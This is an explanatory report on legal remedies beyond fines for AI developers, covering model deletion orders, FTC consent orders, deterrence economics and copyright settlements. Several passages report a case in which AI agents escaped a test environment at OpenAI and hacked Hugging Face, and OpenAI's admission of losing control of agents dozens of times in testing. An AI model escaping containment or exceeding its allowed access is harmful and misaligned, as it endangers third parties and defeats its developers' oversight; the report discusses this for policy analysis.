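# Remedies beyond fines for harms from AI developers

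## What regulators can order besides fines, and why they want to

A legal remedy is what a court or regulator orders after finding a breach of the law or settling a case about one. The most familiar remedy against companies is a fine. Regulators and courts can also order a company to stop doing something or to take a specific step, such as deleting a product, taking it off the market, testing it differently, publishing facts about it, or letting an outsider in to check. They have long used such orders against polluters, drug makers and banks, and since 2019 they have also used them against companies that build artificial intelligence.

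An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so an order to delete or withdraw a model is essentially an order about who may keep the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a company that makes one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a frontier developer.

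On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at the company and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

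The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the remedies in its title. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, backed by punishment for contempt. Abatement is a court-ordered clean-up of a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms the public. Civil penalties are fines. Many cases of this sort end before judgment in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated terms, with penalties for breaking them. The company usually settles without admitting wrongdoing.

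### The legal powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Locke Lord, the FTC's orders to destroy algorithms trace back to its 2019 case over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. State attorneys general can use their own states' consumer-protection statutes and the much older law of public nuisance. California relies on both against OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's unfair trade practices law.

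In Europe, Article 58(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national data protection authorities reprimand a company, order it to bring its use of personal data into compliance, ban that use temporarily or permanently, and order it to erase data. They can also fine the company, either in addition to these measures or instead of them. Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has also let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

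Only the AI Act among these laws specifically addresses general-purpose AI. The rest protect consumers, the public and people's data, so a regulator who wants to use them against a frontier developer has to describe the danger in those terms. This is why Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading customers about its safeguards as well as endangering the public.

| What the order requires | Who can order it | Example |
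|---|---|---|
| Delete a model (a model deletion order, or "algorithmic disgorgement" in FTC cases) | The FTC, usually by consent order | Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete models as well as data, as Locke Lord recounts |
| Suspend or restrict a model, withdraw it from the market, or recall it | Data protection authorities under the GDPR; the European Commission under the AI Act | Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 |
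| Change how the company trains and tests | Courts, at the request of the FTC or a state | California's request against OpenAI, which the court has yet to decide |
| Disclose information | State attorneys general by subpoena; the European Commission by formal request | California's subpoenas to OpenAI, which by the California Attorney General's account produced little |
| Run a public information campaign | Italy's data protection authority | A six-month campaign about ChatGPT, in a 2024 decision that a court later annulled |
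| Accept an outside monitor or assessor | Courts and the FTC, usually by consent order | The independent privacy assessor in Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC |

### When a fine deters

The usual economic account of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker, who set it out in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if

**p × F > G**

where *p* is the chance that a regulator discovers the breach and wins the case, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by the breach. If a breach earns $10 million and the company has one chance in five of paying for it, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

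California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer that fails to do either, makes prohibited false statements, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier draft of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

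The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts when it filed for a stock-market listing, so its revenue can be compared with the fines. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure is about $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation in just under eight minutes. The $10 million in the earlier draft would have taken an hour and eighteen minutes.

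The percentage fine looks far more serious, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, which matters for a company growing this fast. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Adding Nolan's $1.4 billion for the third quarter makes about $2.6 billion for nine months. Fourth-quarter revenue was presumably between that $1.4 billion and the roughly $4.7 billion of the following quarter, so the total for 2025 would be $4 billion to $7.3 billion, and 3% of it $120 million to $220 million. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter merely equals the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be $1.5 billion. A regulator could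 then threaten a much larger fine by waiting until 2027 than by acting in 2026.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer of this size releases a model a week early by skipping a legally required safety test, and that the head start raises one week's revenue by a tenth, or about $130 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it at the third-quarter rate | Chance of paying needed to deter a $130 million breach |
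|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| AI Act, fine in 2026 | $120–220 million | 16 to 29 hours | 59% at best; at the low end, cannot deter |
| AI Act, fine in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days | About 9% |

Revenue overstates the gain, since extra customers cost money to serve. At the 15% adjusted operating margin that Nolan reports, the early release is worth about $20 million. The SB 53 penalty is still only a twentieth of that, unless a court finds many violations where the attorney general might have found one; the penalty clause has no rule for counting them. A fine at the AI Act's 2027 ceiling would deter a $20 million breach even if the chance of paying were only slightly above 1%. A turnover-based fine can therefore be a substantial deterrent, depending on the Commission's willingness to go near the maximum and on *p*,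 the chance of paying.

Nobody knows *p* for frontier developers, but there are reasons to think it is low for anything that happens inside the company before a release. The California complaint notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control of the agents. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator can hardly count on detecting what the developer itself misses. And the chance of paying a fine is zero where the conduct falls outside the statute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

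*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can build on. Punishment was never the law's main purpose. Its $1 million penalty applies to companies that withhold or falsify paperwork or break their own rules, and people who suffer harm can still sue for damages. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

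### Harms larger than the company

A legislature could fix most of the problems with that calculation by raising the maximum fine, but this would not help when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company can lose no more than it has, so its calculation leaves out any harm beyond that amount.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September 2026, by Nolan's account, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. If an accident would cost the world $1 trillion, a precaution that lowers its probability by one in a thousand is worth $1 billion to the world. The same precaution is worth only about $147 million to a company that can lose no more than $146.6 billion. If the precaution costs $500 million, a company that considers only its own losses will decline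 it. A fine of $10 trillion would not change that decision, because the company could not pay the excess.

The cut-off is less sharp in practice, because shareholders would also lose the business itself, which may be worth far more than its cash, and the people who run AI companies presumably care whether a catastrophe happens. Insurance can also help, because an insurer with more money than the developer would charge more for careless work. But Franzen reported that Anthropic warned investors in its filing of liabilities that insurance may not cover.

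SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could pay for a harm at the bottom of that range many times over, so the obstacle there is the statutory cap on fines. The judgment-proof problem, where a developer can't pay for the harm it causes, begins with larger disasters, the ones that worry people most about frontier models.

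The best argument for orders that act before the harm, such as a suspension or a required test, is that they can work however much money the company has. A judge can also jail an executive who defies an injunction. But someone has to see the danger in time to ask for the order.

### The case for fines

Fines are convenient for regulators, which advocates of stronger remedies tend to overlook. A fine takes one decision and one payment. The regulator doesn't need engineers to check whether a model has been deleted from every server or whether a new test is any good, and engineers who can do this are scarce and expensive.

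Fines also let the company decide how to prevent harm, and it knows its own systems better than a judge does. If a court wrote a detailed testing protocol into an injunction in 2026, the protocol might be obsolete by 2028. A fine also transfers money without destroying anything, whereas deleting or suspending a useful model hurts innocent customers who rely on it.

Courts can annul fines on appeal. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, and within days a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Luxembourg judges largely upheld the findings against Amazon but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Orders can also fail on appeal, but by then an urgent order may already have changed the product, while an annulled fine leaves only legal bills.

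Where the law allows both, a regulator can combine a fine that punishes a past breach with an order that deals with future ones. Facebook's settlement over Cambridge Analytica, for example, included a $5 billion fine and a 20-year consent order.

### AMG Capital v. FTC

The FTC often lacks that choice. For decades it went straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions, and also asked the judge to make defendants hand back their gains. In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion for making payday loans on misleading terms. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC cannot use section 13(b) to obtain such payments.

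The Commission can still seek compensation more slowly, by winning an administrative case and then suing under section 19, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can go to court more directly when a company breaks one of its consumer-protection rules. It can seek civil penalties for breaches of certain rules and statutes, including those on children's privacy, and for breaches of an existing order. An AI developer that deceives its customers for the first time, without breaking any of these rules or statutes, may therefore owe no fine.

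The Commission can still quickly get a consent order, which also lets it fine a company for later violations when it could not fine the first. Once the company has signed the order, each later violation can cost it upwards of $50,000.

The FTC began ordering model deletion before *AMG*, so that ruling did not prompt the practice. The Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy its algorithms in 2019 and announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, three months before the ruling. Locke Lord suggests that the shift may reflect complaints from consumer advocates that fines had failed to deter large technology companies. That explanation fits the 2019 order better, since the Commission could still seek money then. *AMG* most likely made the FTC more reliant on orders it already favored.

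State attorneys general were never subject to section 13(b), so the ruling did not affect their powers. California can ask for penalties, profits and an injunction in the same complaint, and has done so.

### What has followed AI harms so far

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined how often remedies follow harm from AI systems. They used 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository of AI controversies, with entries up to December 2024. Three researchers read the incidents and found 671 in which something tangible had followed. They drew 200 of these at random and used them to build a list of ten types of response. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, code the whole set. On a sample that people had also coded, the model was right about what had happened 87% of the time and about who had done it 79% of the time.

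| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and government (220) |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Punishment, such as a fine, ban or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and government (101) |
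| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and government (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

Whoever was responsible issued a statement in half the incidents, by far the most common response. About one in ten incidents led to a change to the system. Regulators investigated in 220 cases and punished in 101, but they are hardly ever recorded as being behind a redesign.

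That last figure probably understates regulators' influence. Xiao and colleagues attribute most removals and recalls to companies, but one of their examples, Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles, followed regulators' concerns about safety. Companies also make changes they never announce, which a repository based mainly on news reports will miss. The smaller counts are rough, given the reported rate of coding errors.

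The numbers are of limited use in choosing between fines and orders because the punishment category combines them. It includes both a Swedish fine on the police for using facial recognition and the FTC's five-year ban on the same technology at Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain. Xiao and colleagues found that cases brought by regulators were much more likely to have concrete consequences than private ones, but regulators pick their cases and may pick the strong ones. The researchers also did not check whether punished developers later behaved better than those that only apologized.

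### Two tests

Two questions help assess whether an order did any good, which is separate from whether it was lawful or severe. The first is whether the remedy led the developer, or others watching, to act differently. The second is whether that change would reduce frontier-level risk, meaning the chance of very large harm from a frontier model, such as a major cyberattack, help with weapons, or loss of control over AI agents.

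A change to the product or the company's procedures counts for much more than a press statement, especially if the company had no plan to make it. The effect on other developers matters too, because regulators will only ever reach a few directly. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits European authorities with winning real improvements through negotiation and temporary bans, but adds that it takes formal enforcement to set precedent and show the wider market what the rules are.

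The second question is harder, and a remedy can do well on the first but fail the second. Deleting its models was a real loss to Everalbum, but it doesn't affect whether an AI agent can break into a hospital's network. Even a remedy that targets a frontier model can fail the second question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment, so an order that only kept a model off the market would not have stopped them.

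## Orders to delete a model: the legal record

Most of the remedies regulators use against AI companies were first used in other industries, but model deletion is newer. The FTC first ordered it in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica. Its 2021 order against Everalbum provided much of the wording for later cases.

### The terms of the Everalbum order

Everalbum ran Ever, a phone app for storing photos. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and the FTC alleged that it then used customers' pictures to develop its own face recognition technology. According to the FTC, the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, although the company had already switched it on for nearly everyone. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting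 or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines, counted from the day the order was issued:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them | 90 days |
| Any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users | 90 days |

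A face embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a picture of a face to compare it with other faces. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of anyone who consented in time. The definition of the models has no such exception, so Everalbum had to delete any model built with Ever users' faces, even if all of those users later consented.

The company had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require the FTC to inspect the company's servers, and whether an outsider could verify such a deletion is a hard technical question. The FTC kept the right to demand records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees, and pose as a customer. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring civil penalties.

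Everalbum could keep anything that a government agency requested or that the law required it to preserve, including evidence in a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete the material and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement within 30 days after the obligation ended. This exception probably mattered little for a photo app, but a frontier developer facing a dozen copyright suits might have to keep a model as evidence for years after being ordered to delete it.

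The order also let Everalbum keep its engineers and what they had learned, and it could start training a replacement on properly obtained photos the next day. Everalbum did not have to recover copies of the models from customers who already had them.

### The FTC's cases

The table lists the best-known cases. Its descriptions of the breaches come mostly from *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law review article by Christina Lee of George Washington University. The breaches are the FTC's allegations, which the companies mostly neither admitted nor denied.

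| Company and year | Alleged breach | What had to go |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Told Facebook users that its app would not collect identifiable information, then collected it | The data and any algorithms or equations that came from it, within ten days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Photos, face embeddings and models |
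| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Collected children's data through its Kurbo weight-loss program without proper notice or parental consent | Data without parental consent, and any model built with children's data from Kurbo |
| Edmodo, an online education platform, 2023 | Collected children's data without direct notice or verifiable parental consent | The improperly collected data and models built with it |
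| Ring, a maker of home cameras, 2023 | Gave hundreds of employees and contractors access to customers' videos | Videos from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed, face embeddings, and models built with the videos, unless deletion was infeasible |
| Rite Aid, settled December 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Shoppers' photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |
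| Avast, an antivirus company, 2024 | Unlawfully collected users' data and passed it to others | The data and models derived from it; Avast also had to tell recipients to delete what they had |

The list is incomplete. Lee counted at least nine settlements with a deletion term after Cambridge Analytica, including 2024 cases against X-Mode and Cerebral.

The first model deletion order was against Cambridge Analytica, which had already gone out of business when the FTC filed its complaint and did not oppose the FTC staff's motion for a decision. All the later orders were settlements.

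Ring, which Amazon owns, got more lenient terms than Everalbum. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as coming from the videos its staff had reviewed. Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible, as long as its chief executive named the model and explained the problem in a sworn statement within 90 days.

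Amazon itself settled a separate case over its Alexa voice assistant at about the same time. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), the company had to delete inactive children's accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and could no longer train its algorithms on them. The settlement did not require Amazon to delete its existing models. The FTC chose this lighter remedy for what was probably the most widely used AI product in any of these cases.

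The deletion clauses for Everalbum and Ring don't include the models' names or sizes, so outsiders can only estimate how large they were. Face recognition networks of the late 2010s typically had tens of millions of weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. A small company that has the photos can train another face recognition model fairly cheaply, whereas a single frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

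None of these orders covered a frontier model, and a frontier developer would have more reason than Everalbum to fight such an order in court. Because the FTC's targets either settled or failed to appear, the agency never had to prove in these cases that it can force an unwilling company to delete a model.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor who wrote the other main article on the subject, *The Deletion Remedy*, thinks the FTC can probably still order deletion after the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling. That ruling stopped the agency from using section 13(b) to make companies hand over past profits. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review of both articles for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Wilf-Townsend reasons that deletion is an ordinary injunction because it takes no money and is forward-looking. On this view, "algorithmic disgorgement" is a misnomer, and it is convenient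 to drop the term because the Court ruled out disgorgement.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Lee argues that the FTC and others have been using one name for two remedies. She calls the remedy *data-based* when a model must be deleted because the company obtained its training data unlawfully, regardless of what the model does, and *use-based* when it must be deleted because using it harms people, even if its training was lawful.

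The justifications differ too. Data-based deletion rests on the principle that wrongdoers should not keep what they gain from the wrong. Lee compares it to the rule in US criminal trials that excludes evidence the police found through an illegal search, and any further evidence it led them to. Use-based deletion is closer to a product recall, in which a manufacturer may have to take back a dangerous toaster even if it broke no rule in making it.

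A mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide sued its developer, Character.AI, and asked for the model to be destroyed on two separate grounds. She argued that the company had trained the model on her son's intimate data and that the product was dangerous.

The Rite Aid case falls somewhere between the two. The pharmacy chain bought face recognition systems from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, it did not test the technology's accuracy before using it and failed to train employees properly. Staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee searched a child because of a false match. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the technology and did not claim that the company had gathered the images unlawfully.

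Yet the deletion clause, as the law firm Mintz (2024) quotes it, covers only models or algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from the shoppers' images. Lee points out that these may not include the model that made the false matches, because the vendors could have trained it on entirely different data. If so, the order did not cover that model, and the vendors could go on selling it. The protection for Rite Aid's customers came from a different term in the same settlement, which banned the company from using face recognition for five years.

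Lee has two main objections to deletion, both arising because companies build AI products on top of each other's models. A deletion order may have little effect on the company at fault, which can be elsewhere in the supply chain. It may also badly hurt others who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital running its own software on the same underlying model.

These objections apply to both kinds of deletion but are stronger against the use-based kind, because harmful use usually depends on who is using the model and how. Lee notes that product-safety regulators can take milder steps, from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production with refunds. Deleting the model skips all of them. Jotwell quotes her as allowing deletion where the offense is egregious "or the magnitude of the potential harm great", while doubting that many cases qualify.

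Frontier-level risk is about the clearest candidate for that exception, but it is also where the legal record is least useful. The FTC's orders have all identified the models to be deleted by the data used to develop them, and a dangerous model may have learned all its capabilities from lawful data.

### Whether deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend objects to the FTC's practice, which he describes as a "no bad bytes" rule. Under this rule, a company that obtained any of its training data unlawfully must delete the whole model, regardless of how much that data contributed. He thinks the logic of disgorgement does not support deleting the leading language models, which learn from immense collections of text.

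Suppose a model is worth $10 billion and its developer obtained a thousandth of the training data unlawfully. If all the data contributed equally, the unlawful part accounts for $10 million of the value. Deleting the model would cost the developer a thousand times that and take the model away from all its customers.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If little of it does, deletion might still be right, depending on how culpable the developer was, how the hardships balance, and whether a milder remedy would do, such as filtering the model's output or using machine unlearning (techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch). Kaminski likes the article but doubts the test, because one attraction of deletion is that nobody has to put a dollar figure on a privacy harm, and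 the test would bring back an equally difficult valuation.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, AI researchers in Japan, make the opposite case in *Position* (2026). They argue that a developer that deletes the unlawful files but keeps the model keeps nearly everything it gained, because it has still saved the cost of buying the data and reached the market earlier than it could have done honestly. If the worst that can happen is a manageable penalty, taking the data becomes a sensible business decision, a problem economists call moral hazard.

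Utsunomiya and colleagues also dispute the assumption in the $10 million calculation that all data contributes equally. Citing earlier research on the value of data, they say performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and curated books. A thousandth of the data could then be worth much more than a thousandth of the model. To support extending the remedy to the model itself, they cite a 1990 trade-secrets case in which a US appeals court accepted an injunction as a way to cancel a competitor's unfair head start.

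Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, gave much the same reason for the Everalbum order. Weil (2021), another law firm, quotes her as wanting violators to give up both the data and its benefits, "here, the algorithms".

If a remedy takes away exactly what the developer gained, then *F* equals *G*, and Becker's condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *G*, fails unless the regulator catches every breach. So a deletion remedy fitted to the value of the unlawful data would be fair but would deter very little without an added fine, which the FTC often cannot impose for a first breach.

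Deletion deters largely because it is disproportionate. That is a real argument for it, but a crude one, because the cost depends on what the model is worth rather than on what the company did. The same breach might cost a photo app very little and OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. A regulator may also hesitate to use a penalty that large, which lowers *p* and undoes some of the deterrence.

As a middle option, Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest that a developer that used unlawful data could go back to the last copy of the model saved before that data went in, and resume training on clean data. Developers save such copies at intervals during training. If the unlawful data went in late, this would cost much less than starting over. The developer would lose its head start, and customers would eventually get a model back.

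All of this assumes the model still has value when the order arrives. The order against Everalbum became final in May 2021, more than four years after the company launched its face-grouping feature in February 2017. A June 2023 order required Ring to delete models built on videos from before March 2018. Frontier developers often replace their best model within months. At the FTC's pace, a deletion order would reach a model the developer had already retired, unless the regulator wrote the order to cover successors too.

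### The FTC changes course

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The Commission had accused Rytr in 2024 of offering a tool that could generate fake customer reviews, and the company had agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model.

The FTC's reasons for dropping the Rytr order still matter for deletion. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the Commission found that its complaint had not described a breach of the law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, and the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a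 customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and now chaired the Commission, had compared the original case to blaming the makers of pencils and printers for false advertisements. The FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. According to Inside Privacy, this was the first time the agency had used the plan to drop an order.

Given this reasoning about general-purpose tools, the Commission is unlikely to order use-based deletion of a chatbot. Its next privacy case suggests that it has also lost interest in data-based deletion, even though deceiving people about their data remains plainly illegal.

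On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. In 2014, contrary to its privacy policy, OkCupid had given its users' photos and other personal data to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained face recognition models on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai's founder had asked for the data when some OkCupid executives were investors in his company.

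This case looks a lot like Everalbum, in which a company also broke its promises about people's photos and the photos ended up in a face recognition model, but the remedy was very different. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. The companies paid nothing. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also lacks the privacy program and user notices that many earlier settlements included.

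Mark Meador, one of the two commissioners who had voted to drop the Rytr order, said at a privacy conference the same day that people view deletions of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available but that a remedy has to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford also note that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had no deletion term.

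The settlement's text does not require Clarifai to delete data or models, but the company apparently deleted both. Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos, and on April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had deleted any models trained on them. The certificate suggests that FTC staff had asked Clarifai about the photos, and Trahan was publicly pressing for more.

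Clarifai could use the data for up to twelve years. It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The case is close to the situation that worries Utsunomiya and colleagues, except that Clarifai also deleted the models, though long after they could have helped it build a business.

A future Commission could resume ordering deletion, and a company that trains a model today might have to answer to that Commission. Deletion is also harder to undo than other remedies when politics shift. The FTC could release Everalbum from the rest of its order, as it released Rytr, but Everalbum has already deleted the models.

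### Copyright and the Anthropic settlement

Courts have firmer authority to order destruction in copyright cases. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order, as part of its final judgment, the destruction of infringing copies and of the "articles by means of which" they could be reproduced. Congress wrote this with items such as printing plates and film negatives in mind.

A model could fall under either part. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the weights can themselves be a copy, because they are stored in stable files and people can sometimes extract recognizable works from them. If a court disagreed, the copyright owner could still argue that the model is a tool for making copies, like a printing plate. In both cases, a judge may order destruction only if the owner wins, and is not required to.

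Several writers and publishers suing AI developers have asked courts to order model deletion, and their cases are the most likely to put a frontier model at risk of it. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

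The largest case to settle so far was against Anthropic. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission from the authors. But Anthropic still faced a trial for downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library. It settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

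Besides paying, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it made from them. It did not have to delete or retrain any Claude model. The authors gave up only their claims over past conduct, so Anthropic got no license to use their books in the future.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the law should not let a developer delete the files but keep the model. Their argument assumes, however, that training on copyrighted work without permission is itself infringement, which Judge Alsup had rejected. Because he had ruled the training lawful, the authors suing Anthropic had little basis for demanding that it delete its models. The $1.5 billion settlement Anthropic agreed to in September 2025 was still more than the company's revenue for a whole quarter.

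### States and other countries

In 2022 Texas sought a deletion order against Meta, a much larger company than any on the FTC's list. The state sued Meta for running face recognition on photos that people had uploaded to Facebook, and asked the court to order the destruction of any neural network that Meta had trained or improved with unlawfully captured biometric data. The case settled without that term. Plaintiffs in an earlier Illinois class action over the same conduct had not asked for deletion, and the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook had not required it for face recognition.

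South Korea went further in January 2025, when its Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, the Chinese payments company, to destroy a model that rated how likely each KakaoPay user was to run short of funds. Alipay had built the model using the personal information of about 40 million KakaoPay users, which the commission found KakaoPay and Apple Pay had sent to Alipay without proper consent. The commission also fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay.

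The Korean regulator gave its order directly to the company that had the model. In the Rite Aid and Avast cases, the FTC only required the company that had shared the data to write to the recipients and request deletion, and Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if a recipient refused. The OkCupid order did not even require a letter. However, Alipay's model was a credit-scoring tool for a single market, which is very different from a frontier model.

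European data protection authorities may have the same power. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said that if a company used personal data unlawfully to develop an AI model, an authority could, depending on the circumstances, order it to erase the model itself. The opinion covers frontier models as well as small ones, since most large language models are trained on text that includes personal data.

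### What companies did afterward

The most detailed account of what a company did after a deletion order comes from Paravision, the name Everalbum took in September 2021. In its compliance report to the FTC, which covers the year to May 2022, the company said that it had filed all three sworn statements on time and that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on Ever users' data. It said it now trained on public datasets, pictures of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, whose contracts required them to obtain consent.

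Paravision changed how it got its data, but it is less clear how much of the change was due to the FTC's order. The company had closed the Ever app in September 2020, eight months before the order became final, so it had already lost its old source of photos. It may have closed the app because of the investigation, in which case the FTC still deserves some credit. The new arrangement leaves suppliers abroad to obtain consent. Paravision requires this by contract, but its customers would find it hard to check.

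Deletion did not put the company out of the market, either. The same report describes its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world on a leading series of face recognition tests. Supporters of deletion can see this as a good result, because the company gave up what it had wrongly gained and still found a lawful way to compete. But it also suggests that the company could bear the loss, which would make deletion a weak deterrent to others. All of this is the company's own account, though given under penalty of perjury.

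There is little evidence about repeat breaches. Baker Botts notes that Rite Aid had been under an FTC order on information security since 2010, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had violated it. But the 2010 order did not involve deleting models, so the case mainly shows that a company can be under a consent order for more than a decade and still be accused of violating it. Facebook's history with the FTC suggests the same. None of the cases described here involves a company rebuilding a model it had sworn to delete, though without inspections it isn't clear how the FTC would find out.

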